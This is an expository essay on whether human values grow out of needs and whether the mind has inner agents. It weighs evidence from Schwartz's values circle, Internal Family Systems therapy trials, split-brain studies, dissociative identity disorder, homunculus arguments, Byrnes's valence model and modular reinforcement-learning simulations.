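Schwartz also predicts how the ten values relate to one another, and arranges them in a circle. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security, followed by conformity and tradition, which share a segment. The last two are benevolence, which is care for people close to oneself, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature.

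Neighbouring values are compatible because the same actions often serve both. Working late to win a promotion serves both achievement and power. Opposite values conflict because serving one usually gets in the way of the other. Someone who pushes a rival aside to win a promotion acts against benevolence. Anna's loyalty to her friends belongs under benevolence, so the theory predicts that people who share that loyalty will tend to rate caring for strangers highly and to rate wealth and control over others lower.

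To test the circle, researchers ask people how important each value is to them. In one questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be loyal to friends, and say how similar each person is to them. The researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of answers, and a program uses these correlations to place the answers on a map. Two answers appear close together if they tend to rise and fall together, and far apart if one tends to be high when the other is low. The program isn't given the value that each answer belongs to, so the theory fails if the answers are scattered or in a different order from the one it predicts.

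Chance would rarely produce the predicted order, because nine segments can be arranged around a circle in 20,160 ways, even when rotations and mirror images count as the same arrangement. Samples from dozens of countries have produced roughly the expected order, though researchers usually allow some swaps between neighbours, which makes the test easier to pass.

The negative correlations between opposite values are weaker evidence than the order of the values. Some people rate everything as very important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all their answers. A person's ten scores then add up to zero, so if some rise, others must fall. If all ten vary equally, this correction alone makes the average correlation between pairs −1/9, or about −0.11, even if nobody feels any conflict between the values. The correction doesn't favour any particular order, however.

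The boundaries between the values are also less certain than their order. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed a survey from 20 European countries and had to merge some neighbouring values because they were so closely correlated, leaving seven. The survey had only two or three questions for each value, which makes it hard to tell neighbours apart. But Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values. If he is right, the number of values depends on how finely researchers choose to divide the circle, and the number of needs may be partly a matter of choice too.

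Even if people's values fit Schwartz's circle perfectly, that wouldn't confirm his claim about where values come from. The circle depends on which goals people can pursue together, and achievement would conflict with benevolence in the same way if people had learned both from television. Schwartz's values also resemble items on the lists of needs, as self-direction does autonomy and achievement does competence, but this is weak evidence because he had theories of needs in mind when he drew up his list.

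Universal needs also can't explain on their own why people rank values differently. Suppose Anna puts friendship first and her brother puts success first, although both need company and competence. Those needs could explain why each cares about both friendship and success, but their different rankings must come from something else, such as temperament, upbringing or how well each need has been met.

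### Mammalian, cognitive and cultural contributions

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose that human values can be informally divided into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the inherited, mammalian part, they use the seven emotional systems on Panksepp's list. For example, a parent's devotion would depend on the care system, while baby-naming customs would belong to culture.

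Sarma and Hay had artificial intelligence in mind. A household robot that knew only that meat is nutritious might cook the family's pet, because it would not know what the pet meant to the family. Many researchers want AI systems to learn human values by watching people's choices. Sarma and Hay suggest first giving these systems a rough picture of mammalian emotions, so that they need fewer examples. The systems would learn the cultural part of human values later, from books, films and behaviour.

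The proposal is useful outside robotics too, because it implies that many apparent conflicts between people's values are superficial. In an example Sarma and Hay borrow from negotiation theory, one friend wants Indian food for dinner and the other wants Italian. If the first actually wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, Thai food would satisfy both. Sarma and Hay suggest that people from different cultures may similarly take opposing positions while sharing the same underlying values.

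That may be true of some conflicts, but shared values can also cause them. Two colleagues who both want to be the most respected person in the office have the same value, but only one of them can get what they want. Schwartz's circle suggests a further limit, because values such as power and universalism conflict even within one person, who would still have to choose between them after understanding both perfectly.

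Sarma and Hay present no data of their own. They rely on a rough division in which the older regions beneath the cortex provide emotion and the cortex provides cognition. Richman and colleagues' work suggests that this division is too simple, since mice's choice between food and water depended on activity from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. The three contributions may also not be separable. If a boy learns from his family that crying is shameful, his culture has changed what sets off an inherited emotion, so there is no obvious way to say how much of his pride in being tough is mammalian.

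Sarma and Hay suggest a future test in which a program would watch videos of people and other mammals, infer the goals behind their behaviour, and compare them. If the mammalian part of the theory is right, the two sets of goals should overlap a good deal. But the program could infer the same goal from behaviour produced by different mechanisms. A mouse and a lonely widower may both seek company, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the widower's love for his old friends grew out of a need he shares with the mouse.

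### Do needs cause values?

Most of this evidence shows only correlation. People who feel competent are happier, but happiness might also make them feel competent, or a good income might contribute to both. The link from needs to values has the same problem. A woman may value independence because she needs autonomy, or she may feel that need more strongly because her parents taught her to value independence.

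If needs cause values, then changing how well a need is met should change what people value, though the direction isn't obvious. An unmet need might make its object more important, as hunger does with food. Or people might come to value what they can get and lose interest in what is out of reach.

Schwartz reports that people generally give more weight to values they can easily pursue. Those with jobs that allow a lot of freedom, for instance, come to care more about self-direction. The opposite is true of security and power, which people value more when they have lived through economic hardship and social upheaval. A theory in which values simply reflect unmet needs would explain the findings on security and power, but not why people with little freedom at work care less about self-direction than people with a lot of it.

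People who value freedom may also choose freer jobs, which the comparison between occupations can't rule out. Experiments can avoid this problem, at least for short-term changes. In 2008, Sheldon and Tim Kasser made people think about threats, such as death or economic hardship, and then asked about their goals. Compared with other participants, these people placed more importance on money, popularity and appearance relative to personal growth and close relationships. This is better evidence of causation than a survey, because chance determined who thought about a threat.

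This is still far from showing that a lasting value grew out of a need. A goal that becomes more important after a few minutes of worry may lose that importance within hours, and participants may have wanted money only as protection against the threat. Researchers would have to follow people for years, measuring their needs and values before and after a change they didn't choose, such as a factory closure. If the workers came to value security more, the researchers would also have to check whether they still did after being safe for a long time.

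## What do therapy and split-brain patients show about inner parts?

A questionnaire about needs or values assumes that each person has one set of answers. People who believe in inner agents usually point to two groups who seem to have more than one set. Clients in Internal Family Systems therapy hold conversations with their parts, and split-brain patients' two hands occasionally work against each other.

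### How Schwartz came to believe in parts

Around 1981, Richard Schwartz (not the psychologist who arranged values in a circle) was trying to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families behaved. When this didn't work, he asked his patients why. *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy*, by the journalist McAllen (2025), gives his account of their answers. When something bad happened, an inner critic attacked them. The attack reached a part that felt worthless and lonely, and that feeling was so dreadful that a binge came as a rescue. Schwartz thought at first that his patients had multiple personalities, until he noticed parts in himself.

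Richard Schwartz now insists that parts are not symbols or metaphors. He told Kseib (2021), in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, that people are born with them, and that trauma only forces them out of useful roles and into destructive ones. He also noticed that clients who separated from their parts became curious, calm, confident and compassionate. According to AAAP's *Dr. Richard C. Schwartz*, he named this inner essence the Self and was amazed to find it even in severely traumatised patients.

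The patients' descriptions are useful clinical evidence, and any theory of bulimia should explain why a binge so often follows self-criticism. But patients who said "part of me" may have meant only "one of my motives", and a family therapist may have been more inclined than most to interpret these parts as members of a quarrelling family.

### What happens in a session

*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of the therapy, unblending and unburdening. Suppose Eric, who can't refuse requests, tries it. He starts with something he notices in the moment, perhaps a tightness in his throat when he imagines saying no. The therapist asks how he feels towards the tightness. If he is annoyed, the therapist treats the annoyance as another part and turns to it. They continue until Eric feels some compassion for the tightness, which the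 therapist takes as a sign that the Self is present.

Unburdening comes after the protectors have given permission. Eric imagines meeting the frightened child he once was and comforting him. He might then picture the child's fear as smoke and let it blow away.

Not everyone can get answers from an inner part. Schwartz asked McAllen to find her scepticism in her body, and she suggested her left abdomen, where she had recently had surgery. When he asked the sceptical part what it feared would happen if it were less sceptical, she waited but got no answer.

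The procedure also makes the claims about the Self hard to test. Therapists attribute anger or fear to a part, and they recognise "Self-like" parts that imitate the Self's calm, so no session could reveal an unkind Self. Many people may well be able to reach a calm and compassionate state, but Sotala suggests that the whole system behaves this way when no subsystem dominates, which would explain the state as well as a Self would.

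### The trials

The first controlled trial tested the therapy on people with arthritis. In *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 39 patients to nine months of the therapy and 40 to a group that received educational material by post. Schwartz was a co-author. At the end, the therapy group reported less overall pain and better physical function. A year later, they still did better on self-rated joint pain, depression and self-compassion. The therapy produced no lasting improvement in anxiety, in confidence about coping, or in disease activity, which rheumatologists assessed without knowing who had received the therapy.

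Nine months of a therapist's attention might well help patients more than leaflets, whatever the therapist believes about parts. Schwartz has written that when these patients listened to their pain, parts answered with threats such as "We're going to cripple you". If parts had that power over the joints, winning them over should have slowed the disease. He could reply that they controlled only the pain, but psychological treatments that don't involve parts can relieve pain too.

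Later studies compared Internal Family Systems with other treatments or had no comparison group. McAllen describes a 2016 pilot study of 37 depressed female students, some of whom received Internal Family Systems and others cognitive behavioural or interpersonal therapy. Depression fell, with no significant difference between the treatments. In a 2021 pilot by Hilary Hodgdon and others, 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) received Internal Family Systems, and 92% of those who completed it no longer met the criteria for the disorder. The pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway.

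The newest trial is the most informative so far. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 people with PTSD to group Internal Family Systems therapy or to a programme called Nature-Based Stress Reduction. Both programmes offered 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Patients in the Internal Family Systems group attended more sessions and were more satisfied. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups, again with no significant difference between them. The trial's registration, as copied in BiotechHunter's *Program for Alleviating and Resolving Trauma and Stress 2*, describes the nature programme as an "attention placebo", meaning it was included to provide attention without the therapy's supposed active ingredient.

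This doesn't prove that the treatments are equally good. A trial with 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for two active treatments, and is less likely to detect a smaller one. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time. The Foundation for Self Leadership funded the trial. IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* calls the foundation the institute's non-profit partner, though the institute says the researchers worked independently.

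A 2025 review by Megan Buys called the therapy promising but asked for larger and more rigorous studies. The American Psychological Association told McAllen it would need much more research before making a recommendation.

### Why a cure wouldn't confirm the theory

A therapy can help people for reasons that have little to do with its theory. Similarly, a navigator can find a ship's position by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere turning around the earth, even though no such sphere exists.

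Psychotherapists call some of these reasons common factors. Nearly all therapies offer a sympathetic listener, an explanation of what is wrong, a procedure to follow and the hope of getting better. In a group, patients also find that others share their troubles. The nature programme offered most of these factors, and its patients improved.

Ally and colleagues studied what changes during the therapy in 30 patients with PTSD, 24 of whom completed the study. On average, PTSD symptoms fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. Those whose symptoms fell most also tended to gain most in "compassionate awareness", a combination of being kinder to oneself and standing back from one's thoughts. But feeling better might make people kinder to themselves, rather than the other way round, and without a comparison group the researchers couldn't attribute either change to the therapy. They also note that their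 measures were designed for mindfulness training and didn't capture the processes that unblending is supposed to involve. The results suggest that compassion may matter, but they don't show whether it matters that the compassion is directed at a part.

A better test would compare the same therapy with and without talk of parts. Half the therapists could ask about "the part of you that feels ashamed" and the other half about "your feeling of shame", with the same number of sessions and the same warmth. If clients in the first group did much better, the idea of parts would be contributing to the improvement. Even then, it might help the way a vivid image helps people remember a list, whether or not the mind really has parts.

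### Memory reconsolidation

Supporters of the therapy often say that unburdening works through memory reconsolidation. When an animal recalls something, the memory can become unstable for a few hours, and the brain has to store it again. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone. They later played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdala, a region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats were much less afraid when tested afterwards. The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't just heard the tone.

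On this account, Eric feels safe and cared for while he recalls that disagreeing at home was dangerous. The memory leads him to expect punishment, and when none comes, his brain stores a revised version.

The evidence for reconsolidation in animals is good, but the evidence that it can be used to change people's fears is mixed. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that a learned fear didn't return if they reminded people of it shortly before teaching them that the signal they feared was now harmless. Chalkia and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and didn't find the effect.

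Extinction is a rival explanation for what happens in therapy. Eric could acquire a new memory that disagreeing is safe, which competes with the old one without changing it. Ally and colleagues themselves describe unburdening as a form of imaginal exposure, in which a person faces a frightening memory in imagination, and extinction is a standard explanation of why exposure works. If the fear was only extinguished, it can return after a delay or in a new place, but it should stay away if the old memory was rewritten. Ally and colleagues tested their patients two weeks after the last group session, which is too soon to tell which of these happened.

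If reconsolidation explained the benefit, it would support Sotala's later view of protectors as learned rules more than Schwartz's view of them as inner people, because the rats lost their fear without any negotiation.

### Do therapists create the parts they find?

Clients are supposed to discover their parts, not invent them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, doubts that the distinction is so clear. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he argues that people experience their minds roughly as their culture and therapists tell them to. When he tried the exercises himself, he found no parts.

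The book Alexander was reviewing, by the Internal Family Systems therapist Robert Falconer, gives him an example. A few clients meet something that denies being a part and claims to be a demon that entered from outside. Falconer believes these claims. Alexander observes that a suspicious number of these clients were themselves therapists in this tradition, and that Falconer, who thinks about demons a great deal, has repeatedly acquired new ones.

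This is a problem for anyone who believes in parts because clients report them. Reports of demons are just as sincere, come from the same procedure, and sometimes precede a dramatic recovery. If this doesn't show that demons exist, it doesn't show that parts are individuals either.

But suggestion can't be the only cause. Therapists usually tell such clients, firmly and repeatedly, that the hostile voice is a well-meaning part of them, and some clients refuse to believe it. Alexander thinks these clients have encountered a feeling so unlike the rest of them that they can't accept it as their own. He thinks suggestion exaggerates divisions that already exist and makes them seem like separate characters. He doesn't conclude that the mind is unitary, since people plainly differ in how separately its different aspects operate.

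Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy can also do harm. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, warn that encouraging people to divide themselves into parts may disorganise those who already struggle to tell what is real. Studies of the therapy have excluded people with psychosis, but Brownstone and colleagues suspect from their clinical observations that some therapists use it with such patients. They also mention a lawsuit in which a former client claimed to have acquired false memories. In 2025, New York magazine reported allegations by former patients of the Castlewood Treatment Center that aggressive work with parts had led them to "remember" abuse that never happened. The IFS Institute replied that the techniques described violated its protocols, which warn therapists against confirming recovered memories without other evidence.

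Nobody knows how common such harms are. Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events, but only 26 patients started treatment. A harm that affects one patient in twenty would have about a one in four chance of not appearing in a group that small.

### Split-brain patients

The evidence from split-brain patients doesn't depend on a therapist's encouragement. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The 2020 review *Split-Brain* reports that decades of research have studied a relatively small group of patients, and that surgeons cut more of the fibres in some than in others.

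Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the classic experiments, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues briefly showed a split-brain patient a picture on the left. The patient would often report seeing nothing, yet the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the matching object by touch.

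In Gazzaniga's best-known test, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up plausible reasons for behaviour whose causes it doesn't know.

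The interpreter is a problem for Internal Family Systems as well as for the idea of a unified self. A client who is asked what a part fears may, like the man with the shovel, give a sensible answer without access to the cause. The comparison is limited because surgery had cut the man off from information that an ordinary client's brain may still be able to use.

### Two minds or one?

Many scientists took these experiments to show that the operation creates two conscious minds. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) states that each hemisphere has its own private experience. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view after testing two patients in detail. Wherever something appeared in the visual field, the patients could report its presence and location, in words or with either hand. But they couldn't say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right.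 Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness.

Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other. If the right hemisphere begins to turn the eyes or move a muscle in the face, for example, the left can notice and respond. Each hemisphere also has some control over both arms. With a little practice, two minds could then look like one. The patients had lived with their divided brains for years, so this explanation is hard to rule out, and the question remains open. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) still treats the patients' unity as only apparent.

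### Two sets of values?

Even if split-brain patients have two streams of experience, both could serve one set of values. The most suggestive evidence that the hemispheres' values differ comes from conflicts between the hands. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. They regard this as an annoying malfunction and don't report another personality taking control. Their testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the hemisphere that speaks may not know what the other one wants.

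Researchers have occasionally been able to question the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga's group studied a teenager, P.S., whose right hemisphere could understand questions and spell answers with letter tiles. When asked aloud what job he wanted, he said he would be a draftsman, but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". This is weak evidence that the hemispheres had different ambitions, because many boys with intact brains would also give either answer, depending on the day. Sperry and colleagues, by contrast, found that the hemispheres largely agreed. When they showed photographs to the right hemispheres of two patients, the patients reacted warmly to relatives and gave Hitler a thumbs-down, much as their left hemispheres would have done.

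One reason to expect the two hemispheres to agree is that the operation leaves the deeper structures of the brain connected. *An information integration theory of consciousness* suggests that this is why emotional arousal seems to reach both sides. These structures include the hypothalamus, which contains the neurons for hunger and thirst. If values grow out of needs, both hemispheres are still responding to the same needs. They also share the years of learning before the operation.

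Split-brain surgery separates the left and right hemispheres, but most theories of parts don't divide the mind that way. Therapists don't claim, for example, that protectors are in the left hemisphere and exiles in the right. Even if a patient clearly had two agents after surgery, that wouldn't show that an intact brain contains them, because cutting the connection may have created the division.

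### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have two or more distinct identities, often with gaps in memory between them. One explanation is that a child who suffers severe abuse copes by keeping the experience apart from the rest of the mind, and separate identities develop around it. Many patients report such abuse, which supports this explanation. Another is that therapists and popular culture teach suggestible people to interpret their distress as a sign of separate identities. Alexander favors the second explanation, recalling that diagnoses multiplied in the 1980s, when some therapists were looking for the disorder, and became much rarer once they stopped.

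Both accounts could be partly right, if trauma makes some people prone to dissociation and their culture determines what form it takes. The identities may also be less separate than they seem to the patient. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who reported that one identity couldn't remember what another had learned, and found that the information had transferred between identities.

Treatment studies haven't yet settled much. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes the first randomised trial, in which 59 patients with dissociative identity disorder (DID) or a similar disorder had individual therapy, alone or with a group programme to help them cope. Dissociative symptoms didn't improve with either treatment. Whatever causes the disorder, it is a poor guide to ordinary minds, because memory gaps are what make its identities look like separate people.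 Anna has no such gaps, and on the sofa she remembers why she wanted to go to the café.

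## Are the parts really agents?

Even if clients in therapy described their minds accurately, inner agents might not explain much. If Anna wants company because a part of her wants company, we still have to ask why that part wants it, and whether it has parts of its own.

### The little person in the head

Vision gives the clearest example of the objection. Suppose someone says that Anna sees the bus because a small person inside her head looks at the images from her eyes. That person would also have to see, and would need a still smaller person to do it. Philosophers call the inner person a homunculus, Latin for "little man". In *The Self*, Minsky (2005) thinks that the idea of a single inner Self stops people from asking how their minds work. If they ask how memory works, for example, they are satisfied with the answer that the Self knows how to remember things.

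The philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced the term "homunculus fallacy" in 1971. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, explains that Kenny was mainly warning against misusing language by applying words that describe human beings, such as "sees", to things that aren't enough like human beings. The endless series of inner people is a separate problem, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had an answer to it.

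*The personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson) describes how psychologists in the 1960s broke down abilities such as perceiving depth into simpler tasks and assigned each task to a subsystem. Dennett pointed out that the series of inner agents ends if each one is simpler than the one it helps to explain. Eventually the tasks are so simple that a mechanism can do them, and we don't need to credit it with beliefs or goals. The components can even compete. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett describes neurons as robots that struggle to survive in the brain, although they aren't conscious in any rich sense.

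In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Sober (1982) argues that even clever homunculi could explain some things. If surgeons found little people running a man's body, the discovery would help explain how he avoids walking into walls. But it wouldn't explain what seeing is, because the little people can see too. Similarly, an animal might digest a meal with the help of a parasite, but the parasite's digestion would need explaining as well.

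Sober's distinction helps us judge Richard Schwartz's parts, which are much like people. An inner child who was terrified of angry adults might explain why Eric agreed to work last Saturday. The main problem with that explanation is the lack of evidence that the child exists. But a theory of values also has to explain what it is to fear rejection or care about a friend, and an inner child who already fears and cares can't explain that.

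### A protector that hides a memory

Suppose Eric's mind goes blank whenever a conversation turns to his childhood home, and his therapist says that a protector wants to keep a memory hidden. Taken literally, this means the protector knows what the memory contains, believes it would overwhelm Eric, and chooses ways to distract him. Such a protector would need nearly as much intelligence as Eric, so it fails Dennett's test. Jean-Paul Sartre raised a similar problem for Freud's idea of a censor that keeps some thoughts out of consciousness. To suppress a thought, the censor would have to know what the thought was about.

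A simpler protector would need only three components. One detects cues that often come before the memory, such as a raised voice. Another moves Eric's attention to something else. The third strengthens the link between the first two whenever the distraction brings relief. None of them needs to represent what happened in the memory, just as a smoke alarm doesn't need to identify what is burning. This protector passes Dennett's test, and "wants to keep the memory hidden" is a convenient summary of what it does. Sotala's later account of the "confuser" is similar.

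Three simple components couldn't hold a conversation with a therapist on their own, but Eric could supply the language and general knowledge. Minsky describes people as having "sub-personalities" for work, family or love, which differ in their goals but share most of the person's skills and common sense. So when a part seems to answer the therapist, it may be Eric who is speaking, while a particular set of memories and goals is active.

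A distinction that Drayson attributes to the philosopher Stephen Stich makes it harder to credit the protector with beliefs. People can usually report their beliefs and combine them in reasoning. They can't do either with the information the brain uses in early vision, for instance to find the edges of objects, so Stich didn't count that information as belief. In Sotala's account, Eric's planner can't directly access what the protector is trying to prevent. The more isolated the protector's information is, the more it resembles the information used in early vision rather than a belief. This is awkward for the idea of subagents, because the isolation that is supposed to make them separate also weakens the case that they have the beliefs they need to count as agents.

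A defender could reply that the protector might reason with its own information even if the rest of Eric can't use it. That would make it much more like an agent, but someone would have to show that it can reason this way.

### Can part of a brain want anything?

Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, would object even to saying that the simple protector literally wants something. Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, argue that only a whole animal can want, believe or decide, and that saying a brain does so is a "mereological fallacy", a confusion of parts with wholes. It is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly, when only the whole aeroplane does. They accept that some descriptions apply to parts of an animal, since a leg can hurt.

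Their argument relies on the connection between states of mind and behaviour. *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024) attributes to Wittgenstein the view that this connection is part of what it means to want an apple, although wanting one doesn't entail behaving in any particular way. Bennett and Hacker give the example of a small girl who sees a cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. Her behaviour shows that she thinks the cat is there, whereas no part of her brain can toddle over to the sofa or look puzzled when there is no cat.

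Dennett replies that parts of a brain can "sort of" believe things, as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. He thinks brain processes are similar enough to believing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least say that her father is a doctor and point to his office. They also ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

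Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to introduce new concepts, and Balderas Rosas notes that a derived or metaphorical use of a word can avoid the fallacy. Someone could define "the protector wants X" to mean only that it sends bids for actions that usually lead to X. This is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions that would follow only if the protector were a person. A therapist who says that the protector would feel hurt if Eric ignored it, or that it will keep a promise, is assuming much more than that it sends bids.

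### Modules without a point of view

Some theories describe conflict between parts of the mind without treating those parts as agents. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), the psychologist Robert Kurzban describes the mind as a large collection of modules that natural selection shaped for particular jobs. Like a heart, a module has a function but no point of view.

Visual illusions show how modules can conflict. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. The system that judges their length by eye doesn't use the measurement. Kurzban thinks people hold inconsistent beliefs and goals for similar reasons. He also compares some modules to a government's press secretary, who presents decisions favourably without always knowing the real reasons for them. If he is right, Anna could condemn laziness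 on Friday morning and lie on the sofa that evening without any part of her trying to deceive the others.

Modules explain isolation more simply than subagents do, since two systems can disagree just because they aren't connected. They also fit the evidence that different neurons promote hunger and thirst. But they don't explain protectors as well. Natural selection can't have built a module for the temper of Eric's parents, so a more general system would have had to learn what made them angry, and that learning would then be most of the explanation. Modules with fixed jobs also don't explain how Anna invents a new excuse for staying at home, unless they can use her general ability to plan.

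### One valence for each thought

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, uses a single learning system to explain conflict. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, he proposes that the brain assigns each thought a valence, a number that measures how motivating the thought is. A thought with positive valence stays active and may lead to action. If the valence is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that swims in one direction while things go well and otherwise tumbles until it faces another.

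Valence is closer to wanting than to liking, so the thought of getting a sweater can motivate someone even if they won't enjoy climbing the stairs to fetch it. Innate drives such as hunger and pain affect valence, so many needs can influence behaviour through one signal.

Byrnes gives the example of mixed feelings about going to the gym. The thought of keeping a New Year's resolution is appealing, but the thought of a loud, cold and smelly room is not. Both thoughts are about the same trip, so the trip itself has no fixed valence. In *Valence & Normativity*, the second post in the series, he suggests that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of its components' valences, with weights that depend partly on attention.

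Suppose Anna's friends have a valence of 6 and the noise in the café has a valence of −4. If she imagines laughing with her friends and gives them 80% of the weight, the thought has a valence of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4. If she imagines shouting over the music and gives the noise 80%, the valence is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2. So she can be eager to go and then reluctant a moment later, even though she values her friends and quiet as much as before.

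This explains the effect of framing better than subagents do. Gloor's skier found staying at home less attractive once the description changed from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring", which doesn't require a different agent to have taken over. Byrnes's model could also explain Eric's hidden memory without a protector. If thoughts of his childhood home have negative valence, his brain will tend to discard them before he can examine them.

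The opposite problem, that people often can't stop thinking about things that frighten them, is harder to explain with the model. Byrnes explains it with a separate mechanism, involuntary attention. It is also hard to explain Davidson's man on the tram, who judges that he should stay in his seat even while he leaves it. Byrnes could say that the two thoughts alternate quickly, but that would need evidence.

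The model may also explain every choice too easily. Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. The claim that the brain has one signal with all these effects is more informative, but it assumes a common currency for thoughts, so some of the doubts about that idea apply here too. The weighted average also needs exceptions, since people can hate something and love the idea of fighting it. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says he doesn't know in detail how the brain handles these cases and wouldn't publish the answer if he did, because it could help people build artificial general intelligence.

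### Are there distinct parts at all?

In an online discussion of composite minds, one critic wrote that a composite of several agents is a very poor model of a human mind. The critic added that the idea was much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that it wasn't very useful. The critic gave no evidence for the claim about neuroscientists, but the complaint about usefulness has some merit. Researchers who study hunger, thirst and isolation in mice can explain their results without saying that any group of neurons has beliefs. The idea of subagents may be more useful in therapy, where it at least suggests questions to ask.

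Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, doubts that the parts have clear boundaries. The brain assembles a new configuration of neurons for each input, so he compares inner "agents" to dense regions in a probability distribution over possible circuits.

If Pope is right, asking exactly how many parts Anna has may be like asking exactly how many towns there are on a population map of France. The towns are real, but the map has no sharp line where one ends, and their number depends on how crowded an area has to be to count as a town.

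### What would separate learners be good for?

Even if subsystems aren't agents in the everyday sense, a brain might work better with a separate learner for each need. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), using simulated creatures on a grid. Each creature had to keep four internal levels, such as water or blood sugar, close to a target. Each level fell steadily and rose only when the creature was near the matching resource. The resources were in different corners, so a creature that stayed beside one would run short of the others.

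Some creatures had a single learner that earned reward as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, by reducing a combined measure of all four deviations. Others had four learners that were together about as large as the single one, and each earned reward only when its own level moved closer to its target. Each learner rated every possible move, and the creature usually made the move with the highest total rating. Suppose the food learner rates north 3 and south 1, while the water learner rates north 0 and south 4. South has the higher total, 5 to 3, so the creature will usually go south, where the food learner may learn something about food that it would otherwise have missed.

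Dulberg and colleagues think this is why the divided creatures needed so little random exploration. A single learner did better when it began with a long period of mostly random moves. The divided creatures did as well or better with almost none, and brought their levels under control sooner. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level far above its target. The divided creatures kept the other three levels steady, while the single learners let them drift and didn't clearly recover.

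The formula for the single learner's reward may explain part of the last result. The researchers measured the combined deviation as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. If three levels are 1 unit from their targets and the fourth is on target, correcting one of the three earns √3 − √2, or about 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns only about 0.002. Adding the squares of the deviations instead would have given the same reward in both cases, so the single learner might have done better.

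The divided creatures added up their learners' ratings, so the ratings also had to be on a common scale. This was easy to arrange in the simulation because all four levels had the same target and starting point. None of the learners needed beliefs about the others, so the benefits came from dividing the learning rather than from giving each part a point of view.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper from the same project, suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses a single learner for two resources, so division isn't always necessary. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comments, however, that separate learners appear to be more efficient in complex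 environments.

Both findings make sense because a single learner's task grows quickly as needs are added. If each need has ten possible levels, two needs have 100 combinations and six needs have a million. Six learners with one need each would have only 60 levels to track between them. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives a similar reason for using modules to model human behaviour in natural settings. Evolution might have favoured some division into parts for the same reason, but a brain could also save effort by ignoring most combinations.

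### Observations that could tell the models apart

Subagents, modules and a single valence could all explain why Anna hesitates before leaving the house. To find out which model is best, researchers would need situations where the models' predictions differ.

*Mind Everywhere* lists several signs that a system pursues goals, including persisting despite difficulties and having more than one way to succeed. Suppose Eric always avoids talking about his childhood by changing the subject, and his therapist asks him to stop doing that. As with the "confuser", an agent would immediately try another method, such as starting an argument, while a learned rule would take time to change. But Eric might think of starting an argument himself, so the evidence for a separate agent would be stronger if his new tactic depended on details of a childhood memory that he couldn't report.

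Attention could help test Byrnes's model. If researchers could read Anna's leanings from her brain activity, as Richman and colleagues did with mice choosing between food and water, then under his model the signal should swing back and forth as her attention moved between her friends and the noise, whereas subsystems that send separate bids could both stay active throughout. If Anna gave her friends and the noise equal weight, the thought of going would have a valence of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she should feel mildly in favour rather than torn.

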